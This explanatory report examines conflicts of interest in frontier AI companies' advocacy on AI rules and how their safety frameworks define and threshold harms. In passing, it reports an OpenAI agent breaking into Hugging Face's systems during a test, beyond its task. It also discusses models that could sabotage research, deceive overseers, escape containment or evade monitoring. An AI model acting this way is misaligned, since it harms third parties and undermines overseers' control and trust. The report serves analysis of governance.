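# Conflicts of interest in AI companies' policy advocacy and definitions of safety

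## Why do AI companies have a conflict of interest when they advise on AI rules?

Frontier companies are firms that train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Since the early 2020s, governments in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have been writing rules for these models, including rules on testing them before release and reporting accidents.

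AI companies lobby legislators and spend money on elections, as many industries do. They also explain the technology to officials, propose wording for laws, test their own models for danger, and publish safety frameworks, which are policies stating what dangerous abilities a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Lawmakers and testing bodies have adopted some of the companies' terms, including their working definition of "safety".

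An AI company that advises on AI rules has a conflict of interest because it makes money from the technology that the public may need protection from. This is true of every frontier company, including those that present themselves as careful. Showing that the conflict has distorted a particular piece of advice requires separate evidence.

### What counts as a conflict

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where the political philosopher Dennis Thompson set it out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. A professional has a primary interest that her role obliges her to serve, such as the patient's health for a doctor or the validity of the results for a researcher. She also has secondary interests, such as income, reputation or loyalty to friends. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest tends, under the circumstances, to unduly influence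 her judgement about the primary one. A 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine kept this structure and defined the conflict by the risk of undue influence. A doctor who buys shares in a drug company while running a trial of its drug therefore has a conflict from the day of the purchase, even if she reports the results accurately.

A conflict of interest therefore differs from bias, in which judgement is already distorted, from bad faith, in which someone says what she does not believe, and from corruption, in which she sells her judgement. An honest adviser can have a severe conflict. Most secondary interests are not shameful, since doctors need incomes and companies need revenue. The definition also covers a campaign group whose grants depend on public alarm about AI and an academic whose laboratory relies on company money.

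Ordinary lobbying is mostly not a conflict of interest, because lobbyists have no duty to give impartial judgement. When a company asks a senator to vote against a bill that would cost it money, she knows it is arguing for its own side and knows to discount what it says. The conflict arises when the company takes on a role that carries a duty to someone else. An expert adviser owes officials an accurate account of the technology, a body that drafts a standard has a duty to everyone who will rely on it, and a company that tests its own model before release acts as its own inspector. A company with a stated public mission has voluntarily declared a primary interest, and it invites more trust than an open advocate would get.

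Frontier companies now occupy all of these roles. OpenAI has called for mandatory national regulation and offers Congress its own blueprint, with common testing requirements, independent assessment and rules for reporting incidents. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) describes Politico reporting that Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own bill. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Amba Kak is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for regulation. In the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, she argues that the companies can no longer oppose every rule, so they place themselves "in the driver's seat" instead. She may be right about the motive, but a company that sincerely wanted good rules would also draft some. The argument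 that these companies have a conflict of interest does not depend on their motive.

### The interests at stake

US law requires a company to disclose its finances and risks before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, therefore shows in unusual detail what one frontier company stands to gain and lose. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

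Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 per cent above the quarter before, according to an amended version of the filing summarised in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company has committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Four quarters at the third-quarter pace would bring in about $68 billion. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash at the end of September, but it would need years of fast growth to meet commitments on this scale. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that its customers mostly pay by use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A rule that delayed a new model by three months would therefore reduce Anthropic's income but leave most of its spending unchanged.

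Personal wealth depends on the same outcome. The seven co-founders together own about 10 per cent of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed their first day up 17 per cent, and a move of that size changes the value of the founders' stake by about $25 billion. The founders have promised 80 per cent of their wealth to charity, which reduces their private gain, but they still need the wealth in order to give it away. The listing also made thousands of people millionaires on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, while most existing holders face limits on selling for up to 180 days. During those months, a safety tester whose savings are in company shares has a financial reason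 to hope that her tests find nothing alarming.

OpenAI is under similar pressure, though less of it is public. It had raised more than $185 billion since 2015 and was still not close to profitability in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), which described the leading companies as racing one another to the stock market for capital. OpenAI has filed its draft prospectus confidentially, so its account of regulation as a business risk remains private. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not list before 2027 because it was concentrating on safety concerns. If that was the reason, OpenAI put safety ahead of a commercial timetable, but outsiders cannot check.

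AI companies compete, so each has an interest in how a rule affects its rivals as well as itself. A testing requirement that costs every developer the same amount, for example, burdens the smallest most. A company may also own part of a rival. Google's DeepMind competes with Anthropic, but Google holds a stake in Anthropic that was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

The government is also both a customer and a regulator of AI companies. A company that wants public contracts has reason to avoid annoying the officials it advises, and so to tell them what the current administration wants to hear, which may or may not be that rules should be weak.

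Sincere belief about AI risk is the hardest interest to classify. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely, and nothing in the financial record shows that they were pretending. Anthropic calls its existence a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded developers at the front. Someone who accepts that argument has a moral reason, as well as a financial one, to want Anthropic to stay ahead, and will scrutinize any rule that might slow it down with a clear conscience. Such a belief, which disclosure forms don't cover, can sway judgement at least as strongly as money.

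### What Anthropic told investors about regulation

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some of what Anthropic says there about regulation is standard for any company. It warns that AI laws are changing quickly and differ from place to place, which makes it uncertain what the company can build and sell.

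Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this line, which Axios also quoted, along with the company's examples: officials might open investigations, enforce rules against Anthropic that they do not enforce against its rivals, or treat it worse in decisions about contracts and staff visas. The company is already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but it expects to continue its advocacy.

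Anthropic also lists its own policy proposals among the risks to its business. In passages that Lansing quotes, the company tells investors that it will keep asking for rules that could raise its compliance costs, restrict what it releases and "slow our growth relative to competitors". It adds that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny, and could use them to demand more of it than of rivals that disclose less.

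These statements are evidence that Anthropic foresees that its advocacy could hurt its business, and it made them to shareholders in a document where a misleading statement can lead to a lawsuit. But lawyers write risk factors to cover everything that might later lower the share price, and a list of risks has no natural place for benefits, such as a rule that costs competitors more. Readers therefore cannot tell from the list whether regulation would on balance hurt the company.

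The blogger thezvi reads the same filing more critically in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He takes it to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that the core of its business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic also says it wants industry-wide standards for using AI to speed up AI development, so it is advising on rules for the activity that, if thezvi is right, its commercial future most depends on.

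### Whether the corporate form removes the conflict

Anthropic responds to such worries partly through its corporate structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and it warns investors that pursuing this may mean delaying or abandoning opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses a majority of the directors.

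The details weaken this somewhat. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that it elects only three directly. It nominates a fourth, whom it can neither appoint nor remove without the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The founders also hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters through a single special share. Public shareholders therefore cannot remove the founders for being too cautious, but this protection does not address the founders' own stake in the company.

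Other frontier companies make weaker commitments than Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) rated OpenAI's non-profit foundation as less significant for investors than Anthropic's legal duty, and Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company will not build some products or take some risks, even where they would make money. That may be true, but Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told reporters that the real test of the public-benefit promise will come when keeping it is costly. Anthropic's revenue is rising, so it has not yet faced much of that test.

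### Why officials cannot simply check

A conflict of interest matters less when the people being advised can verify the advice, but policymakers usually cannot verify what AI companies tell them. The companies control the models, including unreleased ones, hold the results of their internal tests, and employ many of the people who know how to run such tests. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier submission to the White House by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, called for regulators to have more visibility into frontier development. The US government has since moved in that direction with a plan to test frontier models before release. In response, *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (May 2026), from the research institute Data & Society, objected that a laboratory test of a model is only one point in a long chain of development and use.

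A company can exploit this gap, deliberately or not, without saying anything false. Suppose it runs twenty tests and tells a legislative committee only about the twelve that bear on the rule it prefers. An outside laboratory could repeat those twelve and confirm every figure, and the committee would still not know about the other eight.

The same knowledge gap makes it hard for regulators to do without industry advice. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, since it gives regulators technical knowledge and a view of what is going on. They propose building expertise in government and civil society. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, starts from the same shortage of knowledge and concludes that legislatures should mostly avoid writing special laws for new technology and rely on general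 law and the courts. This moves the problem to the courts, because a judge in a negligence suit also needs to know what the company knew, although a court can at least order the company to hand over documents.

### From conflict to capture

Critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, when he concluded that regulation is in general "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. In his model, established firms welcome strict rules because such rules keep newcomers out. Later scholars broadened the idea. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a standard volume on the subject in 2013, say capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Under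 this definition, capture can produce weak rules as well as strict ones.

Wei and colleagues argue that regulatory capture requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote a testing law word for word and the law made the public safer at a reasonable cost, that would be industry influence but not capture. If Congress botched a law without any help from the companies, that would be a policy failure but not capture. A company's position on a bill proves little about whether capture has occurred, since support for strict rules fits Stigler's model and opposition fits later models.

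The condition about the public interest is also the harder one to establish, because people disagree about what regulation should achieve. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in early 2024 and collected 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but there was less agreement on the other goals, which included innovation, fairness, competitiveness and privacy. People who agree on who lobbied whom can therefore still disagree about whether an industry has captured its regulator.

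## What do AI companies mean by "safety"?

Frontier AI companies use two working definitions of "safety". In their safety frameworks, it means keeping the chance of a catastrophe low, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. In the documents that describe how a chatbot should behave, it means that the model does what people intend, refuses harmful requests and tells the truth.

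Some laws already reflect the definition of safety as preventing catastrophe. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks, as Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped. California's law requires each large developer to write its own framework, set its own thresholds and comply with the result, so the company writes much of the standard that the state will hold it to.

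### The harms that count

Under most safety frameworks, the company promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a set level of some dangerous ability.

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, so it is not a detached observer of how companies use them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December of that year. Nine contained capability thresholds. The dangers that came up most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

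The table below sets out five frontier companies' frameworks. The first two rows are based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The other three are based on METR's comparison. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Harms tracked | Example of a threshold | What follows |
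|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | A model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost | Safeguards and a published risk report; delay only under certain competitive conditions |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | A model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development as well |
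| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated research; misalignment | A model helps actors with modest resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Mitigations; conditions for halting release and development |
| Meta | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Meta stops development if it cannot reduce the risk |
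| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Mainly scores on benchmark tests | Conditions for halting release, but none for halting development |

The companies agree most closely about chemical and biological weapons and differ widely on other risks. None of Anthropic's current thresholds covers cyberattacks, the field in which OpenAI has reported its most dangerous model. Meta tracks neither automated research nor loss of control. OpenAI studies whether a model could copy itself or undermine its own safeguards, but has set no threshold for either. xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, which commits it to very little.

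Companies also differ over how bad a harm must be to count. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would not meet that definition unless it also did economic damage on that scale. OpenAI says other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms. Anthropic gives no figure and instead describes the worst that advanced AI could do, such as threatening human existence or causing "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It handles the numerical definitions in laws such as California's in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate framework for legal compliance in May, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

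Even companies that track the same harm can set different thresholds for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both worry that AI systems will take over AI research, because new abilities could then appear faster than people can test for them. OpenAI sets its Critical threshold at an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or at development fast enough, for several months, to produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic sets its threshold at a model that could replace its whole research staff, or at a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation.

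In Anthropic's example of the doubling, the computing power behind the best models and the efficiency of the algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If both companies started from the same normal pace, automation that tripled the speed of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's threshold for pace.

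### Why the frameworks cover so few harms

The companies have jointly argued for this narrow focus through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025), frameworks are most useful for harms that meet four conditions: a frontier model makes them more likely than existing tools do, they are severe and widespread, there is a credible path to them, and they could be sudden or irreversible.

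An engineered pandemic fits this description well. A model might give a small group knowledge that a search engine would not, the deaths could run into millions, and nobody could undo the release once the pathogen had spread. An AI hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants over several years fits it badly because, although it may hurt many people, the harm builds up gradually and the employer can correct or withdraw the tool.

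The Forum argues that harms of the first kind call for unusual measures, such as refusing to release a finished model, because there may be no time to react once something goes wrong. It compares this to how governments plan separately for the worst emergencies. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The Forum also says that countries broadly agree about the danger of such events, whereas culture shapes how people see many other AI harms. It adds that many developers manage the wider range of risks through other policies.

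This is a good argument for giving catastrophic harms special treatment, but, as critics point out, it does not show that other harms need no thresholds. The Forum's evidence that "consensus is emerging" about which harms belong in a framework comes largely from its own members' frameworks, and developers outside the Forum have chosen differently. METR found that Cohere, which sells models to businesses, included child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination in its framework, and that the chipmaker Nvidia included large-scale unlawful discrimination. The Forum accepts that companies alone should not decide how much risk is acceptable, and calls for "inclusive public discourse" on the question.

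OpenAI uses a similar filter but also requires that it be able to measure the capability behind a harm. The other conditions are that the harm be plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurement requirement is practical, because it is hard to test for something without a way to measure it. But it means that even a serious harm can stay outside the system of thresholds because the science of testing is immature. OpenAI puts some of these harms in a separate group for further research.

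### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it assessed in the summer of 2026, shows how much of this process takes place inside one company.

OpenAI wrote its threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability in April 2025. A model meets it if, with suitable software tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

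Under the framework, OpenAI's staff run automated tests with warning scores set in advance and send a report of the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study. It then reviews a second report, on safeguards, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, although the board can reverse the decision.

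OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company had already paused some training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and many research tasks involving Astra remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reported that after further tests, the company believed Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold.

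In this situation, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, and in April 2025 it had not yet done so. It expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes the company starting a rewrite only after it had concluded that Astra might already have reached that level.

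OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing a major model, though it may redact or summarise them. It will bring in independent testers if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. These testers can report their findings but have no vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even so, the Astra verdict required OpenAI to add safeguards to a model it wanted to sell, so the internal process can produce a result the company would not have chosen.

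A company's finding that its model has stayed below a threshold is harder to judge. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned a model's ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain the main ways in which the model might pursue goals of its own and how the company had reduced the danger. Anthropic admitted that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for its most capable new models.

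Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its whole policy. The current version has no threshold for automating entry-level research. The nearest equivalent is the much higher threshold in the table, a model that could replace the entire research staff. Anthropic concedes that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. It also still analyses the risk of sabotage, the danger AI R&D-4 was meant to catch, under a separate heading.

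At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and says they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The policy has no such rule for the two people who decide, one of whom is a co-founder with a large stake. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no stake, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, an outside review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version of its report. The board and the trust must also both agree if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

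### Safety as good behaviour

The other meaning of safety concerns how a model tends to act. Researchers call a model aligned if it pursues the goals and respects the values its developers intend. They also want it to refuse requests for dangerous help and to be honest about what it knows and does. This is model-level safety, a judgement about what a model can do or tends to do, apart from any particular use or setting.

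AI companies describe how they want their models to behave in long public documents, such as Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent comes first, and it means understanding what people want and value as well as following their literal instructions. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the new version.

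Good behaviour and dangerous ability require different tests. To find out whether a model could help make a weapon, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but refuses every request to do so behaves well, yet it has crossed the threshold for biological weapons. A much weaker model may cross no threshold even though it flatters its users and invents facts.

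Both meanings matter when a company decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Once a model has a dangerous ability, its tendency to refuse harmful requests becomes part of the case for releasing it. OpenAI may also argue that a model is safe because it follows instructions and applies human values in unfamiliar situations. The company lists behaviour that would count against this claim, including trying to escape a restricted environment and lying to appease a user.

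Anthropic uses similar evidence to argue that its models will not sabotage its work, but warns that this evidence could become unreliable. If AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and are good at deception, they could manipulate the results people rely on. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of evidence at that stage.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The break-in involved both problems, because the agent was able to attack a real company and was also inclined to go outside its task. OpenAI cited it alongside the evidence about Astra when explaining why it was strengthening its safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes different protections for each stage of a model's life. The company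 confines models to closed environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them when its own staff use them, and guards against both misuse and misalignment once the public has access.

The two kinds of safety have different consequences for a model's release. OpenAI has promised not to release a model that reaches its High threshold for biological weapons unless adequate safeguards are in place. But its Preparedness Framework does not by itself prevent the release of a model that is less honest than the Model Spec requires. So it matters which document a company uses to deal with a particular harm.

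### How OpenAI redrew its categories

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger in its first framework, from 2023, but removed it from the April 2025 version. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argued that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole.

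The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that society's need to act does not excuse OpenAI from acting too. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model whose content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that runs against their interests. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI has in mind. Google DeepMind kept harmful manipulation in its own framework, so frontier companies had an alternative to OpenAI's choice.

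OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories. It had a stronger argument for this move, because building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials, special equipment and secret knowledge, and a private company cannot fully study the risk without classified information. OpenAI said it would consult the US government on how to assess the risk.

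The same revision added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once someone else has released an equally dangerous model without them.

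That reasoning depends on what a company compares its model with. It can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in 2023, or measure how much danger the model adds to what is already on the market. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline can hold back a careful company while its competitors continue, and a moving baseline allows "risk creep". Suppose that five companies release models in turn, each raising the chance of a major attack by 10 per cent over the previous level. Each company can say that it added little, but after the fifth release the chance is about 61 per cent higher than at the start.

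Like OpenAI, Google made its promises depend on rivals. The Forum quotes Google's statement that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's conduct has met the condition for relaxing its own safeguards.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic had made the best-known promise of restraint. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide list unilaterally.

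Anthropic had loosened particular rules before, sometimes around the time they took effect. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the short deadline had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard. It said that misuse by outsiders who get past a model's restrictions posed a greater danger than theft by the few employees capable of it. Both explanations are reasonable, but Anthropic was rewriting rules that it had to meet itself.

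Anthropic gave several reasons for the larger change in 2026. Its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a trial ends.

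Anthropic also found that US policy had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that the federal government had made little progress on safety. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models required more than any single company could do. The research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

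Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This may be right, but it depends on a prediction about how rivals would respond to a pause, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The conclusion also suits a company with Anthropic's fixed costs, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to want evidence from someone with less at stake.

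Anthropic's new policy greatly widened an exception that already existed in the old one. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum quoted a provision of the old policy that let Anthropic reconsider its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would still have had to remain more cautious than that developer and press for regulation. Even so, Anthropic now describes the old policy as one that applied regardless of what other developers did, and a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong about the new policy, called the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

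Anthropic still promises to delay models that cross the threshold for automated research in two cases. If it is clearly ahead of all its competitors, it will delay a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every leading competitor can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It has made no promise to wait in the more likely case, in which several companies are close together and some are careless, although it says it would strongly consider doing so.

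In exchange, Anthropic has promised to publish more. Every three to six months, it must report on its models' risks and say whether it believes the benefits justify them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes these reports but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise it would break in practice. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

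### Thresholds for the whole industry

OpenAI has since reached a similar view of what one company can do alone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company complains of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and says that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It proposes that all developers share a set of thresholds and be required to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one.

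The proposal would change what a threshold measures. Existing frameworks mostly test whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, such as help make a pathogen. OpenAI now wants to rely mainly on perplexity, supplemented by other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

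OpenAI has also begun to borrow the idea of a safety case from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue a major training run. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of those industries, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

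## What do critics say these definitions leave out, and do the omissions help the companies?

Some critics say AI companies have borrowed the safety vocabulary of aviation and nuclear engineers but not their long-established methods for judging dangerous machines. Others say the companies' frameworks omit harms that AI already causes, such as unfair hiring. Still others, who fear catastrophe more than the companies do, think the frameworks fail at their main task.

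### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse the AI industry of "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for regulation, so they also take a side in this dispute.

Their argument starts from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the numerical study of risk. Starr separated what engineers can calculate, such as how often a reactor will leak and how many people a leak would kill, from what a society has to decide, such as how many deaths it will accept in exchange for electricity. Engineers cannot calculate an acceptable number of deaths because it depends on what the public values. He thought the technologist's job in a democracy ends with the estimate, and he saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when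 experts also decide how much risk everyone must accept.

Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, which he considered similar to the ordinary risks people already live with. That would allow 100 deaths a year in a city of a million. Many people would find this far too high, but they could see the number and argue for a lower one.

He also noticed that societies measure harm both by the chance of a single event that kills many people and by each person's chance of dying in a given year. He thought armies and autocracies gave too much weight to large events, while democracies considered both measures. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers only large events.

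According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies have taken over the decision that Starr reserved for society. The companies partly accept his principle, since their Frontier Model Forum agrees that they should not decide alone. Legislators have also left some of the decision to them, as California did when it let each developer set its own thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West want new public bodies to make the decision and concede that this could take years or decades. Companies will release many models in that time. Khlaaf and Myers West would apply existing engineering standards to AI in weapons and critical infrastructure.

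### What a capability test misses

System safety is the engineering discipline of assessing whether a whole system, in a stated use and setting, keeps the risk of harm within an accepted limit. A capability test measures what people could do with a model if they misused it, regardless of how its owner plans to use it.

A hospital might want to use a model to summarise patients' records. The developer's capability tests would show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, but a safety engineer would want to know how often the summaries leave out an allergy and whether a tired doctor would notice. The model could stay below every threshold in its developer's framework and still be too dangerous for the hospital to use.

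For this reason, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can certify a model as safe in general. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for how it will fly, and have no test for all vehicles. Khlaaf and Myers West add that capability and alignment tests focus on what a user wants to do or what a model might be trying to do. Engineers also worry about a system that does exactly what people asked and still hurts someone.

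However, some dangers come from the model itself. Knowledge that helps a terrorist is dangerous in any setting, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything its customers will do. Khlaaf and Myers West call many of the feared capabilities speculative, a claim that was easier to defend in 2025, before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. But the break-in also supports their case, because the test environment failed to contain the agent, and containment depends on the whole system.

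### Borrowed terms

The dispute over definitions is partly about whether the limit on risk comes before the safety case. In engineering, someone first sets the limit, and the developer then writes a safety case to show that the system meets it. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that Khlaaf and Myers West examined described using a safety case to set the target for safeguards, so the target came from the same argument that was supposed to show it had been met. AI companies also make claims, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or stating how unlikely it must be.

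"Red-teaming" has changed its meaning too. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to test whether its staff can detect and respond to it. At an AI company, red-teamers usually try to get harmful answers out of a model, and the company uses the results to improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West say this is closer to what engineers call stress testing, and they object that the practice leaves out the setting in which the harm would occur.

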